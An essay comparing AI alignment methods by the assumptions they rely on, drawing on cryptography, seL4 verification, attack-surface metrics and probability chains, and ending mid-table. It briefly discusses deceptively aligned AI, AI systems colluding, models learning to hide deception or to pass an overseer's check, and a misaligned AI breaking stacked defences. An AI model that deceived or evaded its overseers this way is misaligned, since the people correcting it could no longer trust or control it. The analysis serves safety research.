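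If secure public-key encryption exists, then so do one-way functions, the kind that made the hashed password file secure. A key generator turns a string of random bits into a public key and a private key. If the encryption is secure, the function that takes those bits and outputs only the public key is one-way. An attacker who could efficiently reverse it could take a published key, find bits that produce it, and run the key generator on them to get a working private key, which would break the encryption.

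As of October 2026, nobody knows whether the converse is true. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved in 1989 that no black-box construction can build public-key encryption from one-way functions. A black-box construction only runs the function and never uses the details of how it works. *Limits on the Power of Garbling Techniques for Public-Key Encryption* (Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues, 2018) notes that this leaves other techniques open and calls the question a fundamental open problem.

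A design that relies only on the existence of one-way functions therefore needs no stronger an assumption than one that relies on public-key encryption, and as far as anyone knows it needs a weaker one. One-way functions are enough for secret-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom number generators, as Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In* (2022) explains. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), if one-way functions survived and public-key encryption did not, software updates could still carry trustworthy signatures, but strangers could no longer set up a private conversation over the internet without trusting an intermediary.

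These results concern whether any secure scheme exists, but a real system depends on a particular one. If a particular public-key scheme is secure, then its own key generator is one-way, but it doesn't follow that the hash function protecting a password file is too. The assumptions behind two real systems may well not be comparable.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rest on different mathematics and are not affected. A system that relies on one of the weakened schemes may be insecure even if the general claim that secure public-key encryption exists is still true.

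Implications can also depend on background assumptions that are easy to miss. The argument about key generators works only if the random bits are an input that an attacker could recover. A quantum computer can get its randomness from measurements instead, so there may be no such input. In *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions*, Barhoush and Behera (2026) prove that no black-box argument can derive one-way functions, as researchers usually define them for quantum computers, from public-key encryption that runs on quantum computers. This holds even if all keys and messages are classical. A much weaker kind of one-way function does still follow, so the answer depends on exact definitions, which alignment researchers rarely have.

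### Applying implication to the table

Dung and Mai's table allows a rough version of the comparison for all 21 pairs of its seven methods. If each cross represents an assumption, one method assumes no more than another when the second has a cross in every column where the first does.

If unclear marks count as no failure, 9 of the 21 pairs are comparable:

- Representation engineering needs less than RLHF, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization.
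- RLHF needs less than training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization.
- Debate also needs less than training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization.
- Scientist AI needs less than iterated amplification.
- Training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization need the same, because their rows are identical.

If unclear marks count as failures, the number of comparable pairs falls to 8. Debate then counts as having a safety tax, so it no longer needs less than training on AI feedback or weak-to-strong generalization. Scientist AI and iterated amplification now need less than debate, but they are no longer comparable with each other. The other six pairs don't change, because they involve only RLHF, training on AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering, none of which has an unclear mark.

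Representation engineering is not comparable with Scientist AI or iterated amplification on either reading, so no method ranks first by logical strength, whereas small changes to the count put different methods first. Correcting the marks for iterated amplification to match the text would give it crosses under safety tax, deception, collusion and generalization. Representation engineering has crosses under only deception and generalization, so it would then assume less than iterated amplification, but it would still not be comparable with Scientist AI.

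Splitting the safety-tax column into three does not change these comparisons if the methods with a cross in that column incur all three taxes. Splitting any column can make two methods incomparable, but it cannot reverse a strict ordering, because if one method has a cross where another has none, the same will be true in at least one of the new columns.

The comparison can still be wrong if a column is too coarse. The capability growth column, for example, covers both very high capability and sudden jumps. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF has trouble with very high capability because people can no longer judge the outputs, while the speed of progress is not especially relevant. Debate has a similar limit because at some level of capability human judges could not follow the arguments, which they compare to gorillas judging a debate between humans. For training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong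 generalization, the main worry is a sudden jump that leaves the supervising system too weak for the next generation.

With separate columns for the two conditions, these four totals stay the same, but the number of comparable pairs falls from 9 to 5 if unclear marks count as no failure. RLHF and debate no longer assume less than training on AI feedback or weak-to-strong generalization, because each now assumes something that those methods do not. The crosses were originally in the same column even though they represented different assumptions.

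Set inclusion can also miss implications between columns. If AI systems could collude only when they were deceptively aligned, then assuming no deception would entail no collusion. Debate would then need weaker assumptions than RLHF (apart from its possible safety tax), even though debate has a cross under collusion and RLHF does not. Whether collusion requires deception depends on how AI systems work and can't be determined from the table.

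### Asking every method the same questions

Hubinger, then at MIRI, compared 11 proposals without counting anything. He put four questions to each:

- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective it was trained on, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training actually produce a model that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing the lead?
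- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

Hubinger thinks that any account of how to build safe advanced AI with machine learning must answer all four. A count would therefore give every proposal the same score. The useful information is in his 44 prose answers.

The format works especially well for proposals that are nearly the same. Two of the 11 train a model to imitate a person who can consult an earlier version of the model. To check for dangerous behaviour, one has an overseer inspect the model at intervals, while the other makes the overseer's judgement part of the training signal throughout. Hubinger expects the two to have effectively the same outer alignment and performance competitiveness, so the choice depends on the remaining questions. Inspection at intervals may come too late, after a model has learned to hide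 its deception. Constant training against the overseer's judgement might prevent deception from starting, but it might also just teach the model to pass the check. This is close to a comparison by implication, since it sets aside what the proposals share and looks at the assumptions on which they differ.

Readers still wanted grades, and one commenter on the forum version rated all 11 proposals on two criteria of their own, roughly how powerful the method would be and how far they would trust the result. Another soon objected that narrow reward modelling with transparency tools, which had received a medium grade for trust, seemed one of the least trustworthy proposals on the list. The fixed questions at least made it easy to see what the two commenters disagreed about.

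*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a forum post, uses proofs to order some of these methods by the class of problems they could solve in an idealized setting. Imitation learning could solve problems that take a polynomial number of steps. Debate could solve all of these, along with any others that take a polynomial amount of memory. Several versions of amplification reach still larger classes. But the proofs assume that training produces models that are optimal for their objectives, so the ordering shows how powerful each method would be if that were true. It doesn't show which method assumes less.

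### Methods used together

Developers can combine methods. Dung and Mai focus mainly on defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that the system stays safe even if some fail. They compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If any one of the ten is enough for safety and they fail independently, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, ten times the single technique's.

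Even a small chance of a common failure can remove most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats all ten layers, which otherwise fail independently. The stack then fails with probability just over 0.01, which is about 100 million times the figure for full independence and no better than the single technique.

Software experiments suggest that independence is hard to get. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews work that began with Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability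 less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Dung and Mai note that RLHF, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization all rely on the same standard training process, which helps explain why their rows are so similar. Beren Millidge, who argues for stacking methods in *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), concedes that a powerful misaligned system, acting as an adversary, might break every layer at once, although it would have to do so without knowing exactly which defences it faced.

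A method that ranks badly alone can therefore be the best one to add to a stack. Debate has five crosses, more than twice as many as representation engineering, but it covers deception, to which representation engineering is prone. The only cross they share is generalization. Dung and Mai recommend more research on this combination, though nobody knows yet whether debate will work as part of the standard training process. By contrast, adding weak-to-strong generalization to training on AI feedback removes no crosses.

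Scientist AI and representation engineering have no crosses in common, however the unclear marks turn out. But while a second layer can catch deception that the first one misses, it can't reduce the first layer's safety tax, so a stack's safety tax includes that of every layer. This pair therefore still has one cross, for its safety tax, which is the same number as debate with representation engineering if debate's safety tax turns out to be acceptable.

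Every method except Scientist AI is prone to dangerous generalization, so stacking the other six would leave a condition in which all of them might fail. The risk depends on how likely each method is to fail in that condition and whether the failures are independent, which the crosses don't record. If a shared condition gives each of ten layers a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all ten fail in about one case in a thousand. If the condition always defeats every layer, ten layers protect no better than one when it occurs.

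## What computer security learned from measuring trusted parts and exposed parts

Nobody has checked whether alignment methods with fewer assumptions fail less often. Computer security researchers have used two similar measures for decades and have some evidence about how well each predicts security problems. One is the size of a system's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The other is its attack surface, the points through which an attacker can send data to the system or take data from it.

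### Why the trusted part should be small

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes the trusted computing base from a much larger amount of software and hardware "that can misbehave without affecting security". Suppose a computer fetches a digitally signed message from a server that nobody trusts. If anyone alters the message, the signature will no longer match, so the server and the network are outside the base, while the code that checks the signature is inside it.

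Lampson and colleagues make a small correction to the definition. A broken component outside the trusted computing base can still cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but it must not cause the system to grant access it should have refused. The debate safety case makes the same distinction when it tolerates a failure that only leaves a question unanswered.

The classic argument for a small trusted base, made by Saltzer and Schroeder in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that people can inspect all of it. Users notice most bugs because they are annoying, but they don't notice a bug that opens an improper route to data, since ordinary users never try such routes. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if the design is small and simple. A 1972 planning study for the US Air Force had similarly required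 that the mechanism that checks every request be small enough to analyze and test completely. Levchenko was still teaching Saltzer and Schroeder's argument to security students in *Principles* (2017).

Designers can make the trusted base look smaller than it is. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. By 1981, several teams had built secure systems around a small kernel that enforced one set of rules on everything else. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, describes a problem with the program that managed the printer queue. It had to read files of every security classification, so it ran at the highest level. But the rules stopped high-level programs from deleting low-level files, because a deletion can pass information downwards, and the printed files piled up. The designers exempted the program from the rules,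 which meant that the system's security depended on that program as well as on the kernel.

Real systems needed many such exemptions, and the trusted computing base consisted of the kernel plus every exempt program. One system was a guard that passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Its kernel allowed information to flow only upwards. All the downward traffic, which was the dangerous kind, went through exempt programs, so measuring only the kernel would have missed the code that mattered most.

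Rushby preferred to give each component its own narrow job and verify it for that job. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they reach a network. Packet headers have to bypass the encryption, and the software that produces them is too large to verify. So the designer adds a small censor that lets only traffic that looks like legitimate headers through the bypass. The large component can still leak a little data disguised as headers, but the censor is now the only software people need to verify.

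### What the seL4 proofs assume

A microkernel is a kernel reduced to a few basic mechanisms. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as separate programs, each with only the privileges it needs. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts the seL4 microkernel at about 9,000 lines of code and the Linux kernel at 26 million.

In 2009, seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification says. They now say their expanded proofs show that the binary code of the ARM and RISC-V versions implements the specification "and nothing more". The proofs also cover integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can read data without permission).

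None of this would have been feasible for a large kernel. Gernot Heiser, who worked on seL4, writes in *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018) that the original verification took about 12 person-years and that the effort grows with the square of the code size. Linux is about 2,900 times larger, so verifying it would take roughly 100 million person-years if that rule held at that scale.

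The developers publish a list of what the proofs take for granted. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the entries are, in outline:

- Assembly: about 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly code are correct.
- Hardware: nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it behaves as the formal model predicts.
- Hardware management: the kernel handles the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly.
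- Boot code: about 1,200 lines of code start the kernel in the right state.
- Virtual memory: the developers found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker does not force them to be complete here.
- Direct memory access: devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
- Side channels: the hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

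The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked this proof correctly, but they leave these two assumptions off the list because they are "of a different kind." The count is therefore seven or nine, depending on whether they are included.

By a bare count of assumptions, the seL4 kernel got worse during a period in which its developers proved more and asked users to trust less. The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of five things: the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware. On several processor types, an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker, so users no longer have to trust either. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, used to give the amount of assembly code as about 600 lines, so that entry seems to have shrunk too. Yet the list has grown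 from five entries to seven, partly because the developers also proved confidentiality, which needs its own assumption, and because they now list memory and devices separately.

### One entry, one processor

The assumption that 340 lines of assembly are correct and the assumption that "the hardware behaves as modelled" each add one to the count. A careful programmer could read the assembly in a day or two, but the hardware assumption covers a chip with perhaps billions of transistors, whose manufacturer does not publish the full design.

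In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, so its calculations still come out right, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that makes the processor read secret data, then time later memory accesses to see what is in the cache and work out the secret.

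seL4's proofs of functional correctness and integrity still hold, because they depend on the results of instructions and not on their timing. Strictly speaking, the confidentiality theorem also holds, since it covers only the leaks that appear in the hardware model. seL4's developers state that the proof does not cover timing channels, and they write of the side-channel assumption, "We know this not to be the case".

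Under the probability weighting, an assumption that is certainly false adds 1, the maximum, so it cannot add more when somebody finds a practical way to exploit it. A disclosure like Spectre therefore does not change the score, although people whose secrets share a processor with untrusted programs are now in much more danger.

Biggs and colleagues describe a less famous flaw that undermined the assumptions more, a bug in a phone's touchscreen driver (CVE-2017-0563). An attacker could use the driver's access to a communication line inside the phone to overwrite the firmware or the program that starts the operating system, neither of which was signed. The attacker then had control before the kernel began to run, so no proof about the kernel would have helped. A mistake in a touchscreen driver, where most people would not think to look, had made the hardware assumption false.

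### Counting the ways in

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed an attack-surface metric that counts a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs or reported vulnerabilities. The metric was meant only to show whether one version of a system is more secure than another along a fixed set of dimensions.

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later turned this into a procedure:

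1. List the system's methods (pieces of program code) that receive data from outside or send data out. List its channels, such as network connections, and the data items, such as files, that pass information between the system and an attacker.
2. Estimate the damage an attacker could do with each. For a method, this depends on the privileges it runs with. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type.
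3. Estimate the effort the attacker needs, using the access rights required to reach the item.
4. Divide damage by effort.
5. Add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data items.

Suppose that full administrator privileges score 5 for damage and ordinary privileges score 3, while access without a login scores 1 for effort and access with a login scores 3. An administrator-level method that anyone can reach then contributes 5, and an ordinary method that requires a login contributes 1.

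One of their comparisons was between two programs that serve files over the internet, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. The rounded totals are:

| Program | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | 313 | 1 | 18.9 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392 | 1 | 17.6 |

ProFTPD is less exposed through its methods, Wu-FTPD is slightly less exposed through its data, and the two tie on channels. The metric therefore does not rank one above the other overall, and an administrator has to decide which kind of exposure matters more. A reader of Dung and Mai's table faces the same choice when two methods have crosses in different columns. Adding the three figures would give ProFTPD the lower total, 333 against 411, but only because the figures for methods are the largest.

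The weights are also less precise than they look. Most people would agree that administrator privileges are more dangerous than ordinary ones, but nothing in the measurement method shows that the ratio should be 5 to 3. The total also still depends on how finely the code is divided, because splitting one exposed function into two raises it.

Manadhata and Wing tried to validate the metric in three ways. They asked experienced system administrators whether it used the right ingredients. They analysed Microsoft's security bulletins to see whether the same ingredients appeared in real vulnerabilities and were related to their severity. They also found that most of the security patches they examined for the Firefox browser and ProFTPD reduced the measured attack surface. This is decent evidence that the metric's ingredients are relevant. It doesn't show that attackers break into programs with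 lower totals less often, which a buyer choosing between two programs would want to know.

Evidence about where vulnerabilities occur within a single system is better. In 2015, Christopher Theisen and colleagues approximated the attack surface of Windows 8 by taking every program file that appeared in records of crashes. These were 48.4% of the files and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, so a file on the approximate attack surface had about 19 times as many vulnerabilities, on average, as a file off it. (Crash records also favour the files that people use most, which may explain some of the difference.)

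An earlier study of Windows Vista was less encouraging. Thomas Zimmermann, Nachiappan Nagappan and Laurie Williams tested whether standard software measures, such as complexity and the amount of recent change, could predict which parts had vulnerabilities. The parts that the measures flagged usually did have them, but the measures missed most of the vulnerable parts, so a low score was only weak evidence that a part was safe.

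### Are smaller trusted bases safer?

A smaller kernel should have fewer faults simply because it has less code. Biggs and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.5 and 6 faults per thousand lines of code. At those rates, Linux would have about 13,000 to 156,000 faults, and an unverified kernel the size of seL4 would have about 5 to 54.

The kernels differ so much in size that the uncertainty about bug density hardly matters when comparing them. But the density estimates differ by a factor of 12, so for systems closer in size, a program with 10,000 lines could easily have more bugs than one with 50,000. Code size seems to be informative only when programs differ much more in size than they plausibly do in quality.

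Biggs and colleagues wanted more direct evidence, and they believed theirs was the first quantitative study of the question. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical (at least 9 out of 10) as of late 2017. They then imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4, and a bug-free application running on it that needed the network, stored files and the display. For each vulnerability, two of the three researchers independently judged what an attacker could still do to that application, and the third settled disagreements. Three entries had too little information to classify. The other 112 came out as follows:

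| Effect of the microkernel design | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

So a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of the vulnerabilities, and 96% would no longer have been critical. An example from the first row is a faulty driver for a wireless device. In Linux the driver runs inside the kernel, so an attacker could use a malicious packet to crash the machine or perhaps take it over. On a microkernel, the attacker would control the driver and very little else.

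These effects are large and their direction is probably right, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy. Heiser helped create seL4, and the classification is a matter of judgement. The text describes one file-system flaw, CVE-2015-8961, as threatening only availability, but the full table also lists confidentiality and integrity. The imagined application is also a best case because, unlike most existing applications, it encrypts its data and relies on the operating system as little as possible.

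The sample is also clustered. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities have catalogue numbers from 2016 or 2017. Twelve of them, numbered between 2016-8424 and 2016-8436, all received the same score, which suggests that many came from the same piece of code. The study gives a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, but the true uncertainty would be larger if entries are related.

The most important limit of the study's design is that the researchers could judge only which Linux bugs would have done less harm on a different system, not which new bugs that system would have had, because nobody had built it. Real microkernel systems do have serious bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the approach shrinks the attack surface dramatically "without eliminating it completely", and mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial products, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. A stronger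 test would count break-ins over time on comparable systems of both kinds, in similar use and under similar attack.

### What carries over to alignment

Security researchers had two advantages that alignment researchers lack. Lines of code and open network connections have reasonably standard definitions, so two people who measure the same system will get similar numbers. Researchers can also compare those numbers with outcomes, because public catalogues describe many thousands of vulnerabilities and often identify the code at fault. Assumptions in alignment arguments have no agreed unit, and no comparable catalogue traces the failures of AI systems to the assumptions behind their training methods. Without such a catalogue, nobody can tell whether a wrong assumption about raters should weigh more than one about the reward model.

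Even with both advantages, size was most convincing as a guide when one kernel was thousands of times larger than another. The totals in Dung and Mai's table run only from 1 to 6. If assumptions vary in risk at least as much as code varies in bug density, differences that small mean very little.

The seL4 list is easier to borrow than the metrics. Its entries roughly indicate how much each assumption covers, and one also identifies the guarantee that depends on it. The developers also say which parts have had a thorough manual review instead of a proof. An alignment team could publish the same information about its own method without deciding how to add it up. Readers could then see that one entry is equivalent to 340 lines of assembly and another to a whole processor.

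Researchers could also copy the design of the Linux study. They would collect documented failures of AI systems and have two people independently judge whether a different alignment method would have prevented each failure, limited the harm or made no difference. The answers would be less precise than those for Linux, because explaining why a model misbehaved is much harder than finding the faulty line in a driver. But a hundred classified failures would still be more outcome data than any ranking of alignment methods has now.

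## Multiplying the probabilities of assumptions

A fair total for a list of assumptions like seL4's must weight a whole processor differently from 340 lines of assembly. It must also stay the same when an author splits one assumption into several, but the sum of (1 − *p*) can change. Probability theory provides weights that meet both requirements if the person judging the assumptions assigns probabilities consistently.

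Suppose a safety argument needs the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. The chain rule gives the probability that all of them hold:

P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability that one assumption is true if every earlier assumption on the list is true. The rule holds for any claims in any order, whether or not they are related.

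Giving each assumption a weight of −log₂ of its factor, measured in bits, turns the product into a score. An assumption that is certain to be true has a weight of 0, one with a 50% chance has a weight of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the weights add up to −log₂ of the probability that the whole list is true. As before, a lower score is better. Two assumptions, one at 0.95 and the other at 0.95 given the first, score about 0.15 bits together, so they still rank ahead of a single assumption with a 50% chance.

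### Why splitting no longer matters

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 50% to the claim that raters recognise good work of every kind. As a single entry, the claim weighs 1 bit. An author then splits it as before, into the claim that raters recognise good recipes and the claim that if they do, they recognise good work of every kind. The judge gives the first claim 80%, or 0.32 bits. If the first is true, the second is true exactly when the original claim is, so a consistent judge has to give the second 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is 0.68 bits. The total is still 1 bit, and further splits would not change it.

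For the same reason, changes of vocabulary don't affect the score. "Honest in deployment" is true in the same situations whether it takes one claim or two to express, so its probability is the same. The score also agrees with every comparison by logical strength, since a method that assumes no more than another cannot score worse. It also ranks the many pairs of methods that logic leaves unranked, but only because someone has supplied the probabilities.

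The weight of a single assumption, unlike the total, depends on the order in which the assumptions are listed. If the raters and the reward model are each reliable with probability 0.9 and always fail together, whichever is listed first has a weight of 0.15 bits and the other has a weight of zero. The assumption with the largest weight is therefore not necessarily the one most worth fixing.

An assumption that is certainly false has infinite weight. seL4's side-channel assumption is false, so its score for confidentiality would be infinite, while its score for integrity would stay finite. This is more informative than a maximum of 1. But any two methods that each have one assumption known to be false will tie, however good or bad their other assumptions are.

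If the assumptions together are enough for safety, the probability that they all hold is a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe, because it might be safe for some other reason. If safety requires every assumption but they might not be enough, the probability that they all hold is an upper limit. People often multiply the probabilities without saying which kind of list they have.

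### Six stages for Donald Trump

Splitting a claim in two would not change its total if judges were consistent. Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 50%, or 1 bit, and gives its first half 80%. To be consistent, the judge must give the second half 62.5%, assuming the first half is true. Real judges rarely calculate this. They find the second half neither likely nor unlikely and write down 50%, which raises the total to 1.32 bits.

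In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the campaign into six stages: a free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation that a 50% chance of surviving each stage would give Trump a 2% chance overall. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1 in 64, or 6 bits.

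Trump won the nomination. That alone says little about the forecast, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but the conditional numbers are more revealing. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, at which point Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him 75%. (The markets also knew how he had passed the four stages and who was still running, so not all of the gap is an error in the original figures.)

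Silver raised his estimate as the campaign went on. *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by then, so Trump had passed at most two of the six stages, and the original arithmetic would have given him about 6%. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote after the nomination that he had made a big mistake and that 10% or 15% would have been an appropriate early forecast. That forecast implies an average probability of 68% to 73% per stage. In August 2015, anyone would have struggled to tell a 50% stage from a 70% stage, but using 70% instead of 50% for all six stages raises the final estimate more than sevenfold.

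### How the inputs go wrong

Yudkowsky criticised this pattern under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital traces it to several errors, which are easier to see separately.

One is weak conditioning, where the judge multiplies probabilities that make sense today instead of those that would make sense if the earlier stages had already gone well. Silver knew about conditional probability, but imagining that Trump wins four stages changes a person's beliefs much less than watching him do it.

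An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, who would have a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one, who would have a 45% chance. Each stage considered alone then has a 50% probability, as Silver assumed. But the probability of passing all six is 8%, not 1.6%, because Trump is a strong candidate in nearly all the cases where he wins. After he had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two would be 68%, not far from the market's 75%.

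The assumptions behind an alignment method can share a hidden cause. If raters surprisingly turned out to be reliable even on long proofs, that would suggest that supervising AI systems is easier than people had feared, which should also raise the probability that the reward model is faithful. Someone who gives ten assumptions a probability of 0.9 each and multiplies gets 0.35, but if the ten are either all true or all false, the probability that they are all true is 0.9.

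People who estimate probabilities this way also forget alternative routes to the outcome. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he didn't need to win the sixth stage as Silver had imagined it. The product can therefore be a bad estimate for the outcome even when it is a good one for the listed route.

Finally, people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Arbital notes that the market's 75% in March amounted to roughly 80% for getting enough delegates and 90% for surviving the convention after that. Without a market, those figures would have sounded rash, especially to readers who knew that people tend to be overconfident. In a long list, this reluctance can make the product far too low. If an author splits a claim with a probability of 0.9 into ten equally likely steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 0.99. A judge who gives each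 step 0.95, which does not sound pessimistic, ends up with 0.60 for the whole claim.

This judge has overstated each weight by about 0.06 bits, so the score is too high by about 0.06 bits times the number of entries. The bare count therefore still affects the score, through this error. Someone who wants a low probability can exploit this by listing more stages, as Arbital also points out.

Assigning middling probabilities to assumptions can also make their product too high. If a plan needs two unlikely events, the first with a 1% chance and the second with a 1% chance given the first, a judge who never goes below 10% will overestimate the plan's chance of success by a factor of at least 100. The product comes out too low when most of the true probabilities are close to 1, as they usually are when an author has split an argument into many small steps.

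### Experiments on unpacking and listing

Psychologists have studied how the description of an event affects its judged probability, though mostly with lists joined by "or" instead of "and". People judge death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" to be more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) calls such listing "unpacking". They found that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it.

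Participants might have taken the list as a hint from the researchers about what was likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford made the same mistake when they judged a hypothetical emergency patient, so expertise does not remove the effect.

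These results suggest that listing the ways an argument's assumptions can fail would raise the judged probability that the argument fails. The first assumption may fail, or the first may hold and the second fail, or the first two may hold and the third fail, and so on. These possibilities exclude one another, like causes of death, and together they make up the hypothesis that the argument fails. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not test chains of conditional premises.

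They don't show that the shorter description gives the better answer, either. Someone who underestimates the probability of death from "natural causes" because they didn't think of strokes will do better with a list. Some questions also produce the opposite inconsistency. In 1999, Macchi and colleagues asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others about the reverse. The two groups' average answers summed to less than 100%.

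People's probability estimates also depend on how many outcomes the question presents. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that estimates lean towards equal shares for whatever outcomes the analyst has listed, and they suggest that a typical person starts from equal shares and then adjusts too little. Fox and Rottenstreich had reported a similar effect in 2003 with questions about the weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes and a starting point of 1/2, while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven outcomes and a starting point of 1/7. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, found support for the effect but described it as more nuanced and dependent on context than expected.

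If the effect carries over to lists of assumptions, the form of the question could matter a great deal. Consider a method with six assumptions and a judge who knows little about any of them:

| Question | Outcomes offered | Starting point for "all six hold" |
|---|---|---|
| Do all six assumptions hold? | 2 | 50% |
| Which assumption fails first, if any? | 7 | 14% |
| Does each assumption hold, given the earlier ones? | 2, six times | 1.6% |

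A consistent judge would give the same answer in all three cases. Asking in all three ways takes little effort, and a wide spread in the answers suggests that they depend mostly on the format.

### Is multiplying a fallacy?

The chain rule is a theorem, so any mistake must be in the probabilities people put into it or in their choice of stages. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore slightly misleading, since it can make any product of many probabilities look suspect. A more useful test is whether the outcome needs every stage, and whether people imagined the earlier stages coming true before they assigned a probability to each later one.

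Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called one of his blog posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that every figure was conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote in the post had said. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a preserved brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computing. He had also considered the alternative of reviving the body itself, and put its chance of success below 0.1%. Nor was he motivated to be sceptical, since he wanted cryonics to work and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

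Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several earlier steps coming true and grasp everything that would follow. An early version of his model also had so many "other" categories that they alone produced a 75% chance of failure. Still, he thought that building such a model makes people think through the steps, and that two bad examples, his own post and Silver's forecast, prove little about the method in general.

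Kaufman's best example of multiplying probabilities successfully is the conversion funnel. To predict how many people will become customers, a company estimates the share who continue at each step and multiplies the shares. He reports that this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

Funnels avoid the worst difficulty, though, because the company can count how many of the people who reached the fourth step went on to the fifth. Those people have already passed the earlier steps, so the resulting fraction is a conditional probability. Nobody has a collection of alignment methods whose first three assumptions turned out to be true. A judge has to imagine that those assumptions are true, as Silver did, and people find this hard.

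### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that AI is dangerous and is one of the most detailed uses of the method in AI safety. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power over humans and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By "existential catastrophe" he loosely means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. He worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, which later supported a $231,000 contract for a review of his report by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

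The table shows Carlsmith's original figures and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. Each premise is conditional on those above it. The totals in bits use unrounded figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Bits | Superforecasters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
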